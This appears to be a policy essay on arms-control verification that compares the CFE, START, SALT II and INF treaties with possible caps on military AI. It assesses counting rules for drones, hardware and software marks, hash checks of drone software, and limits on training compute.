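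This made the treaty less effective as disarmament but did less harm to its main purpose, which was to prevent a surprise attack. A tank in Siberia would have to travel several thousand kilometres before it could join an attack on Germany, and satellites could watch for that movement.

A dispute about naval forces was more serious. The Soviet Union moved three army divisions to the navy's coastal defence forces and argued that the talks had never covered naval forces. Together with equipment in naval infantry, rocket and civil defence units, this took 5,457 tanks, troop carriers and artillery pieces out of the count. NATO replied that the treaty counted all such equipment on land within the zone, apart from specific exceptions, and that the navy was not one of them.

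The Soviet Union largely gave way in June 1991. It agreed to reduce its holdings by 3,738 weapons, the number in its coastal defence and naval infantry units, and accepted that land-based equipment would generally count regardless of which service had it. But according to the FAS analysis, naval infantry units were not objects of verification. Inspectors could visit them only through challenge inspections, which the host could refuse.

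NATO and the Soviet Union even argued about the number of objects. NATO had expected Moscow to declare about 1,600, but it first declared 895. At the initial quota of 20%, this reduced the number of inspections from an expected 320 to 179. Moscow said it had merged some understrength units and had removed all limited weapons from its chemical, communications and control units, which alone accounted for 360 objects. Some of this may have been true. The United States had also accused Moscow of declaring too few weapons, but later lowered its own estimates considerably.

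Wallner describes similar tricks in 1995. Several countries reduced the number of weapons they had to destroy by labelling some as exports. Russia listed several hundred weapons as due for removal from the zone, although the treaty makes no exception for such weapons, and left its marines and coast guard out of its figures for the flanks.

Other governments knew about nearly all of this at the time. Koulik and Kokoski call the coastal divisions a problem of compliance, because NATO had clearly detected the transfer but had difficulty getting the Soviet Union to reverse it. Better sensors would not have helped much, but clearer wording might have. The June 1991 settlement supplied some of that wording.

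### Why the treaty collapsed

The treaty set ceilings for two blocs, and one of them dissolved in 1991, before the treaty entered into force. The Soviet successor states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves in 1992. The treaty had been designed to balance the two alliances, but it allowed NATO to grow as most of the Soviet Union's former allies later joined it.

The zones also became outdated. When war broke out in Chechnya in 1994, Russia wanted more forces in the Caucasus than the flank limits allowed. It could have only 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units across its whole flank region. Russia was therefore in breach when the limits took effect in November 1995, and the parties agreed to call this a technical violation. In May 1996 they made the flank zone smaller, and Russia accepted more frequent reporting and ten extra inspections a year in the areas removed from the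 zone.

At a 1999 summit in Istanbul, the parties signed an Adapted Treaty that would have replaced the bloc ceilings with limits for each country and territory. It never entered into force. Russia had also promised at the summit to withdraw its forces from Moldova and reduce them in Georgia, and NATO members refused to ratify the new treaty until Russia did so. Russia called this link illegitimate. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia completed ratification.

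Russia announced in July 2007 that it would suspend the original treaty, and in December it stopped sending data and admitting inspectors. NATO countries continued to meet their obligations towards Russia until November 2011, when they stopped meeting some of them. In 2015 Russia also left the Joint Consultative Group, where the parties discussed disputes. It began its formal withdrawal in May 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine, and the withdrawal took effect that November. NATO members responded by suspending the treaty.

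The treaty broke down because of a political dispute, not because inspectors missed a secret army. Russia openly announced that it was closing its bases to inspectors after a quarrel about Georgia, Moldova and the growth of NATO. But inspections required the host's consent. They could not take place in the parts of the Caucasus where there was fighting, and the treaty gave other states no way to keep inspecting Russia once it refused.

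The treaty's design also made the political quarrel harder to settle. The legal text specified blocs and zones that made sense in 1990, and replacing them required ratification by all 30 parties, so any one party could hold up the change. A treaty that was easier to amend might have lasted longer, although it is hard to believe it would have survived the invasion of Ukraine. Simonet, who helped implement the treaty as an adviser to the French delegation, considers the treaty dead but thinks its definitions and inspection procedures could still serve as a model for a ceasefire in Ukraine.

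## What in a military AI system could be counted?

The CFE Treaty could limit tanks because a tank is large, costs millions of dollars and can be in only one place at a time. A quantity cap on State A's drones or State B's hacking software needs a unit that works nearly as well. Inspectors have to be able to see the unit, and it has to be expensive to multiply, or a state could exceed the ceiling whenever it liked. Having more of it should also make a state more dangerous, because otherwise the treaty would limit something that doesn't matter.

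| Unit | Can inspectors see it? | Is it expensive to multiply? | Does the number track military strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone airframe | On site, though small ones are easy to hide | Moderately; small ones cost a few thousand dollars | Fairly well within one class |
| Onboard processor | Only by opening the aircraft | Moderately | Fairly well for autonomous drones |
| Data-centre chip | In large clusters | Yes | Loosely, because the same chips do civilian work |
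| Trained model | No | No | Hardly at all |
| Running copy | Only with access to the computer | No, until the hardware is full | Well for cyber-attack |
| Operator | Partly | Moderately, because training takes time | Only for remotely piloted drones |
| Control station | Partly | No, for small drones | Only for remotely piloted drones |

### Why a count of models fails

Suppose a treaty allowed State B five hacking models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would send a copy to another building in a little over two hours. A target-recognition model for a small drone might take up 100 megabytes, and the same connection would send a copy in under a second.

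Inspectors can count tanks by adding up what they find at each depot, because a tank can't be in two depots at once. Models can't be counted this way, because finding a model on one machine doesn't show how many other machines have it. Reductions are no easier to check. CFE inspectors could watch a crew cut up a tank, but State B could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere.

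A limit of "five models" would be unclear, because State B could fine-tune one model in a hundred slightly different ways or train a single model to do the work of five. State B's strength depends much more on whether it runs a model on ten machines or ten thousand than on how many models it has. A complete ban would be slightly easier to verify than a ceiling, because a single copy would prove a violation, but someone would still have to find it.

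*Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Houser, 1990), a study for the US Department of Energy, listed tagging among the technologies that a follow-on to the CFE Treaty would most need. If every permitted tank has a tag that is hard to forge, inspectors can prove a violation by finding one untagged tank, without a full count. Tags could also work for aircraft, but they would not work for AI models, because copying a model's file also copies the tag inside it.

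### Copies, chips and operators

The number of copies running at once would be a better measure of State B's cyber unit, since each copy can work on a different network. Each copy also needs memory and processing time, so the hardware limits the total. If one copy takes eight chips, a data centre with 10,000 chips can run 1,250 copies. But State B could stop 1,000 of them when inspectors arrived and restart them after the inspectors left.

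Inspectors would do better to count the chips, as they would under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. But a chip count is a crude measure of military strength. The same chips could be used to forecast the weather, and State B would gain strength without buying more chips if its engineers made the model run on four chips instead of eight.

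Drones carry their own, much smaller computers. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), drawing on reporting by The New York Times, Ukrainian investigators have found the same Nvidia module, the Jetson Orin, in four families of Russian weapons. One family is the Molniya, a cheap attack drone. In July 2026, a Molniya carrying the module killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials said operators had sent it towards the station and its software had then chosen the exact target.

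A processor like this is a better unit to count than the software, because somebody has to buy one for every drone. But it sits inside the aircraft, and it has many civilian uses. Controlling the supply is also difficult. One module that Ukraine found in a new Russian cruise missile had a production date of March 2025, three years after Western governments began restricting sales of advanced electronics to Russia.

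Operators and control stations are worse units, because a force needs fewer of them as its drones become more autonomous. A remotely piloted drone usually needs a pilot throughout its flight, so the number of pilots limits how many drones can attack at once. Observer Research Foundation's *A Plague On The Horizon* (2024) points out that very large swarms may need no one to fly them, only people to supervise, launch and repair them. The wreckage of the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia had no radio antennas, so there was no control station to count. A ceiling on drones per operator would avoid this problem in principle, but a state could meet it by calling more soldiers operators.

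### Swarms and existing proposals

A treaty could try to count swarms instead of single drones. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, treats drones as one swarm if they pursue the same objective and autonomously share information that affects their actions. By that definition, a state could turn ten swarms of 200 drones into one swarm of 2,000 with a software update. Kallenborn considers the exchange of information between drones the main limit on a swarm's size, and better computing would raise that limit.

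A swarm may be hard to recognise even in flight. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, one application can already send commands to many drones at once, although the drones do not coordinate with each other. From the ground, they might look much like a swarm. A limit on the number of airframes would not require anyone to tell the two apart.

Proposals for numerical ceilings on drones or swarms are hard to find. Only a few arms control or export control regimes explicitly mention uncrewed vehicles, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*. Much of the writing on military AI is about what systems should be allowed to do. *AI and Arms Control*, for example, argues that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that states could prohibit or regulate specific uses. Nuclear treaties provide the closest precedents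 for counting something that a state can change out of sight.

### How START counted warheads

The nose of a missile hides the number of warheads inside, and a ground crew can quickly load more weapons onto a bomber. START therefore used attribution rules, which counted each missile or bomber of a given type as carrying an agreed number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried. The rules are in Article III of the treaty, in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*. If the agreed number for a missile type was ten, 50 of those missiles counted as 500 of the 6,000 warheads each side could have, even if some were half empty.

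A new type of missile was counted as carrying the most warheads that the state had ever flight-tested on it. Many new missiles also had a minimum count based on throw-weight, roughly the load a missile can deliver. The minimum was 40% of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest tested warhead of 150 kilograms would count as carrying at least five (800 ÷ 150 ≈ 5.3), even if its owner had only tested it with two.

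Each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, for up to 150 bombers. Each Soviet one counted as eight, for up to 180. Nuclear bombers not equipped for these missiles counted as one warhead each. If any bomber of a type could carry the missiles, every bomber of that type counted as a carrier, except those that lacked the equipment and could be told apart from the rest.

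A state could reduce the number of warheads attributed to an existing type of missile, but declaring that it had removed some was not enough. If it removed more than two per missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one, which made the change slower to reverse.

The numbers were also political bargains. New START counted the actual warheads on missiles but only one per bomber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The bombers had room for between 6 and 20 weapons each (Federation of American Scientists, 2010). Sixty bombers with room for 20 each would count as 60 warheads toward the treaty's limit of 1,550 but could carry 1,200. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010), the United States wanted to count the weapons at bomber bases, Russia refused,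 and they compromised on one per bomber. The Center defends the rule on the grounds that bombers are slow and can be recalled, which makes them less useful than missiles for a surprise attack.

### Counting drones by what they could run

The same idea would work for drones if the treaty counted every airframe able to run the capped software, even if it isn't running it now. Under START's rule on types, once Russia had flown one Molniya drone that chose its own target, every Molniya would count as autonomous unless it was visibly different from that one.

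Relying on flight tests, as START did, would work less well for military AI, because engineers can do much of the testing indoors. A Ukrainian specialist told The New York Times that Russia had trained the Molniya drone in simulation to hunt particular objects. A rule based on hardware, like START's 40% rule, would be harder to avoid. It could count any armed drone that has a camera and a processor above an agreed speed.

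Suppose the ceiling is 10,000 autonomous aircraft. State A has that many, plus 100,000 remotely piloted ones whose processors could run the same software. The table shows the results of four counting rules.

| Counting rule | Aircraft counted at first | What State A has to give up | Autonomous aircraft after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only aircraft running the software today | 10,000 | Nothing | 110,000 |
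| Count every aircraft able to run it | 110,000 | 100,000 aircraft | 10,000 |
| Count each remotely piloted aircraft as one-tenth | 20,000 | For example, half of each kind | 55,000 |
| Count every able aircraft, but let State A replace processors | 110,000 | The fast processors in 100,000 aircraft | 10,000, until it refits the others |

The first rule lets State A keep all its aircraft but achieves almost nothing, since one update produces eleven times the permitted force. The second makes the ceiling effective, but State A loses 91% of its aircraft, most of which the treaty was never meant to limit. Few armed forces would accept that. Raising the ceiling to 110,000 would let State A keep them all, but it could then legally make every one of them autonomous.

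Counting each remotely piloted aircraft as a fraction of an autonomous one would let a state exceed the ceiling by updating them all to fly autonomously. The state could hold as many convertible aircraft as the ceiling divided by that fraction. With a ceiling of 10,000, it could end up with 100,000 autonomous aircraft if each convertible one counted as a tenth, and 20,000 if each counted as a half. START made a similar compromise when it attributed fewer cruise missiles to a bomber than it could carry.

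Replacing the processors is the most promising of the four. State A keeps its whole fleet but has to buy and install hardware before it can convert the remotely piloted part. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine* describes a $50 million contract for kits that convert manually operated drones, or about $1,500 a kit. At that price, refitting 100,000 aircraft would cost about $150 million, which is not much for a large state, but the work would take longer than a software update. Janes (2026) reports that deliveries to Ukraine of 50,000 drones with a similar module began in July 2026 and would take months.

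State A would still lose some military capability. The module in those 50,000 drones guides them through the last part of an attack even when the enemy jams their radio and satellite navigation. Without a fast processor, a drone may miss a target that a human has already chosen.

Defensive drones raise a related problem. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) describes interceptors that cost under $2,000 and shoot down Russian attack drones. An interceptor that can recognise and chase another drone can probably run the capped software, so each one would count toward the ceiling. If the treaty exempted interceptors, State A could build 50,000 of them and later load them with software for attacking trucks.

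Negotiators could not rely on a drone's stated role either. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that the same small airframe can become an attack drone, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay when its crew swaps a few parts. The count might have to include civilian drones too, since a police force or an agriculture ministry could hold thousands of suitable aircraft for the army to borrow.

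An airframe count would also miss differences in quality. In the first round of a Pentagon drone competition in 2026, only 24% of the drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). START partly addressed this problem by also capping the total throw-weight of each side's missiles at 3,600 tonnes. A ceiling on the combined payload of State A's drones would at least prevent it from replacing 10,000 small aircraft with 10,000 large ones.

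### Drone production in 2026

A ceiling of 10,000 is low by the standards of the war in Ukraine. Russian companies can supply more than 15,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot normally flies through a camera, each day, deputy prime minister Denis Manturov said in an interview reported by the state news agency TASS. At that rate, the factories would reach the ceiling in 16 hours. Ukraine's top commander put Russia's plans for 2026 at 7.3 million FPV drones, or about 20,000 a day, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Aircraft Output More Than Doubles as Drone Production Surges* (2026).

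Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in July that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and wants to make 20 million (*Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The American programme is much smaller, and Harper reports that its goal is more than 200,000 drones by 2027. The U.S. Department of War expects the average price to fall from $5,000 to $2,300 as orders grow. At the lower price, 10,000 drones would cost $23 million.

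Production is also growing too quickly for a fixed ceiling to stay relevant. Powers reports that deliveries to Ukraine's defence procurement agency in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025.

Most of these drones fly once, so a limit on holdings would miss much of a wartime force. An army that received and fired 15,000 a day could stay below a ceiling of 100,000 throughout a war. The treaty would also need to limit production. START counted each missile from the time it first left the factory, but drones come from many more factories. The second round of the Pentagon's competition alone included 23 models from 19 companies.

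Storage is hard to inspect too. The CFE Treaty's exemption for rooms with narrow doors would be a loophole here, because small drones fit through narrow doors. A single depot could hold thousands of FPV drones, so the treaty's inspection quotas would leave far more room for cheating than they did with the larger weapons it covered.

Long-range drones are somewhat easier to count because they are larger and fewer factories make them. But Ukraine was building about 300 a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, Ukraine would build 10,000 in about 33 days.

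A numerical ceiling would be most practical for large, reusable combat drones, because they need runways and hangars that satellites can watch. It would do little to limit the Molniya, a drone cheap enough to build in huge numbers. Russia chose the Molniya to carry its autonomous software, perhaps for that reason.

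## How could inspectors tell a capped system from a permitted one?

State A's remotely piloted drones and its autonomous drones could come off the same production line and look identical. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with bombers in the second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II), which produced a treaty in June 1979. A B-52 could carry ordinary nuclear bombs or long-range cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets that steer themselves to a target. The treaty put bombers with cruise missiles under a tighter limit, so each side needed a way to tell them from other bombers.

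### The FROD rule in SALT II

The tighter ceiling was 1,320, and it also covered launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. In the declarations reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the United States listed 1,046 of these launchers and 573 heavy bombers, nearly all of them B-52s. Only three of the bombers were equipped for cruise missiles. But under SALT II, as later under START, one equipped bomber made every bomber of its type count, unless the other side could see a difference. Counting all 573 would have brought the American total to 1,619.

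The two leaders signed agreed interpretations along with the treaty. One of them, the Fourth Agreed Statement on the definition of heavy bombers, exempted an aircraft from the count if it had functionally related observable differences (FRODs) showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. A similar rule covered bombers that could not launch cruise missiles. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), in the Federation of American Scientists' text, required that the other side be able to verify a FROD by national technical means. SALT II had no inspections, so this mostly meant satellites. A missing bomb bay would have been a FROD, but a new coat of paint would not, because a repainted bomber can still drop bombs.

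The standard was lower for bomber types that already existed, including the B-52. Any externally visible difference was enough to distinguish those with cruise missiles from those without. A mistake mattered less for these bombers, since a B-52 counted towards the treaty's overall ceiling either way. But a bomber that had once carried cruise missiles could stop counting towards the tighter limit only if it had a functionally related observable difference (FROD).

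SALT II did not count drones ("unarmed, pilotless, guided vehicles") as cruise missiles if their external design set them apart, and both sides promised not to convert one into the other. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, suggests that the Soviet side had wanted to limit all pilotless aircraft because the United States could have deployed long-range drones, supposedly for reconnaissance, and quickly fitted them with warheads.

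### Marks on real aircraft

The treaty never entered into force. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both countries said they would observe the limits, and the United States did so until 1986, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2021). The US Air Force therefore marked its bombers.

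The mark was a "strakelet", a curved fairing where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. According to *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, the fairing on the B-52G model also held larger air inlets, which helped cool several systems, including some that supported the cruise missiles. The mark was therefore loosely connected to the mission. The aviation-history site AirVectors gives the number of B-52Gs equipped with the missiles as 98.

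The Air Force also planned to spend $35 million on strakelets for 96 B-52Hs, or about $365,000 per aircraft. The H model did not need the extra cooling. Its larger engines already distinguished it from other B-52s, as the Soviet Union had recognised, and the Air Force was converting every B-52H. GAO suggested that a special marking might be enough, if the aircraft needed any mark at all.

A strakelet identified the capped aircraft, so a cheat could have left it off. The rule on types gave some protection, because a single unmarked B-52G seen with cruise missiles would have made all the unmarked ones count toward the cap. Marking the capped system would work badly for drones. If State A painted a red stripe on its autonomous drones, a software update could make an unpainted one autonomous without any visible change. It is safer to mark the permitted system with something that shows what it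 cannot do.

The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers functionally related observable differences (FRODs) showing that they could not serve as heavy bombers. It would have had six months from the treaty's entry into force to do so. The negotiators didn't ask for any mark on the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting relative of the Tupolev-95 bomber. They declared it a separate type as long as it kept its anti-submarine configuration.

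Sometimes there was no usable difference between the two. The SS-20, a medium-range Soviet missile, seemed to share many parts with the intercontinental SS-16, and the United States feared it could not tell which one the Soviet Union had deployed. The treaty therefore banned the SS-16 altogether, including production of its third stage. Huisken reports the objection that the Soviet Union could secretly stockpile third stages and turn SS-20s into SS-16s within hours. A war would probably have begun before anyone noticed.

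### The Backfire dispute

The longest argument was over the Tupolev-22M, a Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) traces the argument from 1974 to the signing of the treaty. Early American estimates gave the aircraft a maximum range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, enough to reach the United States. The first version fell short of that range, and the Central Intelligence Agency's later estimates were well below those of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Both agencies agreed that the Backfire could just about fly between continents without refuelling, and that its main purpose was to attack targets around the edge of the Soviet Union and at sea.

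The United States could count the Backfire bomber toward the ceiling because of what it could do, or exempt it because of how the Soviet Union seemed to intend to use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count it, but the Soviet Union refused to count it at all. In 1976, Henry Kissinger offered to allow 275 Backfires outside the ceiling, and that offer also failed. Under Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, the Pentagon's arms control staff called the Backfire "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber", and Brown cared more about protecting American cruise missiles than about counting it.

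The two sides settled on a written Soviet promise. Two days before the signing, Leonid Brezhnev gave Carter a statement that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire intercontinental range, "including by in-flight refueling", and would not increase its production rate. Carter asked for confirmation that this meant 30 a year. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would not answer, and Brezhnev confirmed the figure only after further argument.

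The promise left the aircraft unchanged. Huisken points out that the Backfires then in production had probes for refuelling in the air, so the Soviet Union could have extended their range just by providing tankers. American officials told senators they were confident of detecting Backfires and tankers operating together. But knowing how many tankers were available would have been more useful than a satellite photograph of a Backfire on a runway, which would not have shown whether the Soviet Union was still keeping its promise.

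### Troop carriers, trainers and neutrons

The CFE Treaty had inspectors, so its rules could depend on details visible up close. An armoured command vehicle built on a troop carrier's chassis looked like a troop carrier, but the treaty did not count it as one if it had no gun of 20 millimetres or more and no room inside for an infantry squad. Anyone could check the interior by looking through the door.

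Training aircraft were harder, since many were two-seat versions of fighters and could carry weapons. One of the protocols listed by Koulik and Kokoski covered converting them into unarmed trainers. A state could remove certain Soviet-built models from its count by stripping out the weapon mountings, aiming equipment and firing panels. It could still use the aircraft to teach pilots, but would have to rebuild much of the weapon system before the aircraft could fight. Another protocol set out how to recategorise helicopters that could do several jobs, including attack.

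A treaty can also rely on differences that inspectors cannot see. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that looked too similar for inspectors to rely on appearance. But the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Fujimoto and Benz describe how specialists developed equipment that measured the neutrons the warheads gave off, so that inspectors could distinguish the missiles without much disruption to the base. The Soviet Union could perhaps have passed off an SS-20 as an SS-25 by removing two of its warheads, but the missile would have lost most of its firepower.

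A good mark has to be tied to function, so that a system with the mark cannot do the forbidden job. It also has to be slow to undo. Suppose State A has 100,000 remotely piloted drones and 1,000 technicians. If the technicians can undo the mark in ten minutes per drone, they can convert the whole fleet in about 17 hours. If each drone takes eight hours, they need 100 working days.

### Hardware marks for drones

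If a treaty does not count every drone able to run the capped software, the most direct sign that a drone is permitted is that it lacks a processor fast enough to recognise targets. Inspectors could open a sample of drones and identify the chips, much as inspectors under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) looked inside vehicles.

State A could undo the mark by plugging in a small extra computer, like the one in Ukraine's conversion kits. The treaty could slow this by forbidding spare connectors and mounting points and requiring a hard resin around the electronics. A technician would then have to replace the whole flight computer. The resin would also make repairs harder, so armies would probably resist it.

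The speed limit would also become outdated as software improves. If engineers halve the computation that target recognition needs, a processor that was too slow last year may be fast enough this year. Negotiators could set a lower limit to allow for this, but remotely piloted drones need some computing power to stay level and send video, so a limit set too low would ban the ordinary chips they use.

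Computers outside the drone are a bigger problem. A drone with a slow onboard computer could send its video to a fast computer on the ground, which would find the target and send back steering commands. The ground computer would extend the drone's abilities as a tanker extends a Backfire bomber's range. Jamming could cut the connection, so the drone would be a poorer weapon than a fully autonomous one, but an inspector who looked only at the aircraft would miss its autonomy.

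Another candidate is a control link that the weapon cannot fire without. The warhead's firing circuit would stay open until a radio receiver got a coded signal from an operator. The circuit should be separate from the flight computer so that a software update could not close it. Inspectors could test a few drones by running the flight software with the radio switched off and checking that the circuit stayed open.

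A technician could bypass a simple version of the link with a short piece of wire. A better design would seal the receiver and the detonator in one unit, so that State A would have to replace the whole unit to bypass the link. Even an intact link shows only that a signal arrived, and a computer could have sent it. Proving that a person made the decision would require records of human control over attacks.

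If a drone has no antenna and no cable, nobody can be piloting it. But finding an antenna doesn't prove that someone is, because an autonomous drone can carry one it doesn't use. The radio link would also be the part of the drone most exposed to enemy jamming, so State A would have a strong reason to remove it as soon as a war started.

State A could also store the drone's software in memory that nobody can rewrite, under a seal that breaks if someone opens the case. An update would then require a new chip in every aircraft. The seal would have to cover data as well as programs, because a target-recognition model is a data file. If a sealed program loads "maps" from a memory card, it might also load a model from that card.

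State A could undo the arrangement by replacing the chip, making the computer start from a different memory, or adding a second computer. It could also hide the forbidden function in the sealed software from the beginning and set it to activate on a certain date. Sealed software would seriously handicap an army, which would have to open every drone to respond to new jamming or camouflage. A seal also doesn't prevent tampering. It only lets the next inspector detect it, which may be too late, as with the SS-20.

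Leaving out the processor is the strongest candidate of the three because it removes an ability instead of locking it. Like a numerical ceiling, it would work best on large reusable aircraft, because refitting one takes a workshop. None of the three would help with State B's cyber unit. Its hacking software runs on the same servers as ordinary business software, so inspectors couldn't confirm a cap by checking that a part is missing.

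### Why software leaves no external mark

Loading target-recognition software onto a drone physically changes only the pattern of electrical charge in its memory. The drone's weight, shape and antennas stay the same, so neither satellite photographs nor an instrument like the neutron detector used in INF inspections would reveal the change.

Observers could still watch what the drone does. The SALT II parties followed each other's missile tests partly through telemetry, the radio data a missile sends back in flight, and agreed not to encrypt it where that would impede verification. A drone that repeatedly hits moving targets while its radio is silent is very likely autonomous. But a state that wanted to hide this could transmit meaningless signals or do most of its testing in simulation. It could also install different software after the test.

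Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with nuclear weapons, where verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method exists for detecting harmful behaviour by an AI system in advance. Researchers are trying to explain how a model's internal numbers produce its output, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

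### What code comparison could show

Inspectors could ask for the software itself. In the simplest version, State A would deposit a reference copy, and inspectors would compare it with the files on a sample of drones. A perfect match would prove that those drones held the declared software. Inspectors could also read the ordinary program code, and might find the instruction that makes the drone wait for an operator's approval.

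State A could show inspectors harmless source code and install something different on the drone. Inspectors would therefore need to compile the source code themselves, translating it into the form that runs on the drone, and compare the result with the installed software. Even if the two matched, the step that requires approval might depend on a single setting that an operator can switch off. The model's weights would be harder to inspect than the code, because inspectors cannot read millions of numbers as instructions, and two models might differ only in their safeguards.

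State A would also have good military reasons to refuse. If State B's inspectors had a copy of the target-recognition model in State A's drones, State B could test camouflage against it until the model stopped recognising State B's vehicles. The CFE Treaty required armies to reveal where their tanks were, which was uncomfortable, but this did not show an enemy how to make the tanks' weapons less accurate.

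### What sealed hashes could show

A hash would protect the secret. It is a short code that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can practically recover the file from its hash or construct a different file with the same hash.

To use hashes, State A and State B could first have inspectors test one drone thoroughly, perhaps at a site State A controls, without taking away its software. The inspectors would record the hash of everything in the drone's memory. On later visits, they would calculate the hashes of other drones and compare them with the recorded one. If a dispute arose, State A could show the original files to a neutral expert, who could use the hash to confirm that these were the files State A had declared.

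A computer that the inspectors trust has to do the calculation. If they ask the drone for its own hash, altered software could return the number they expect. They could read the memory chips with their own equipment, or they could send the drone a fresh random number and ask for a hash of that number together with the whole memory, so that State A could not prepare the answer in advance. They would need to cut the drone off from other computers during this test so that it could not get the right answer from an unaltered machine nearby. They would also have to find every memory chip, including any on a hidden second computer.

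A matching hash would show that a drone carried the same software as the one inspectors had tested, at least at the time of the check. But if inspectors had missed a hidden attack mode in the drone they tested, other drones with the same hidden mode would also pass the hash check.

Hashes are poorly suited to military software because it changes often. Any update would change the hash completely, whether State A's programmers had corrected a spelling mistake in a menu or removed the need for an operator's approval, so inspectors would have to examine the software again each time. An army at war might want to update its drones every week.

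## Could limits on training compute or data serve as the cap?

Inspectors who rely on hashes have to come back after every software update. An input cap would limit the computation or data State A uses to train the software. Inspectors could then concentrate on data centres, which stay in one place, instead of 100,000 aircraft.

### A compute limit for armed forces alone

Fujimoto and Benz would limit computation only for military AI, because they think a general limit could harm innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness. The participating states would build a shared system, similar to past nuclear monitoring systems, to track how much computation their military AI projects use. They would also agree on which parts of a project inspectors may see, such as its weights, code, training data or logs.

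Fujimoto and Benz's proposal depends on their untested hypothesis that computation is more closely linked to danger in military AI than in other AI. They want experiments on how computation affects abilities related to autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. They support a treaty limit on computation only if the link proves strong, and they do not suggest a number for the limit.

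Their definition of military AI covers any system that a military institution develops, operates or uses, which makes the limit hard to apply to commercial models. They note that defence contractors already work with AI companies to adapt the most capable of these. Suppose State A's army buys such a model. If the computation used to train it counts towards the military limit, the limit also restricts civilian research, but if it doesn't count, the army can get round the limit by buying models instead of training them.

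### How little computation a narrow system needs

Engineers often estimate training computation with the formula C = 6ND. C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that the model processes. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to produce an output and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If developers train the model on the same data ten times, D includes the tokens from all ten passes.

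Suppose State A trains a targeting model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. This is about 1/80 of the 10^22 FLOP at which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require approval, and a single A100 chip at full speed could finish the training in less than five days. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a stricter proposal by Miotti and Wasil with a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, but even that is about eight times what State A needs.

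Estimates for real and imaginary systems vary enormously.

| System | Training computation (FLOP) | Compared with 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier | About 3 × 10^18 | More than 3,000 times below |
| Imaginary sonar classifier | About 2 × 10^19 | About 460 times below |
| State A's imaginary targeting model | 1.2 × 10^20 | About 80 times below |
| OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 | About 7 × 10^22 | About 7 times above |
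| AlphaGo Zero, which played Go | More than 10^23 | More than 10 times above |

The ResNet-50 figure assumes 90 passes through a standard collection of 1.28 million photographs. The sonar classifier has 100 million weights and trains for ten passes on 10,000 hours of underwater sound, with each second cut into 100 pieces.

The two game-playing systems needed far more computation because they learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a score. Each played a huge number of games against versions of itself. A program that learns in simulation to fight in the air or command a drone swarm might need a similar amount. A limit of 10^22 FLOP could therefore restrict software that learns tactics, but would hardly affect software that recognises tanks or submarines.

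### The American threshold for biological models

The United States once had a separate compute threshold for biology. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe their security measures, say who held the weights, and share the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The order did not ban any model, and its thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set new ones.

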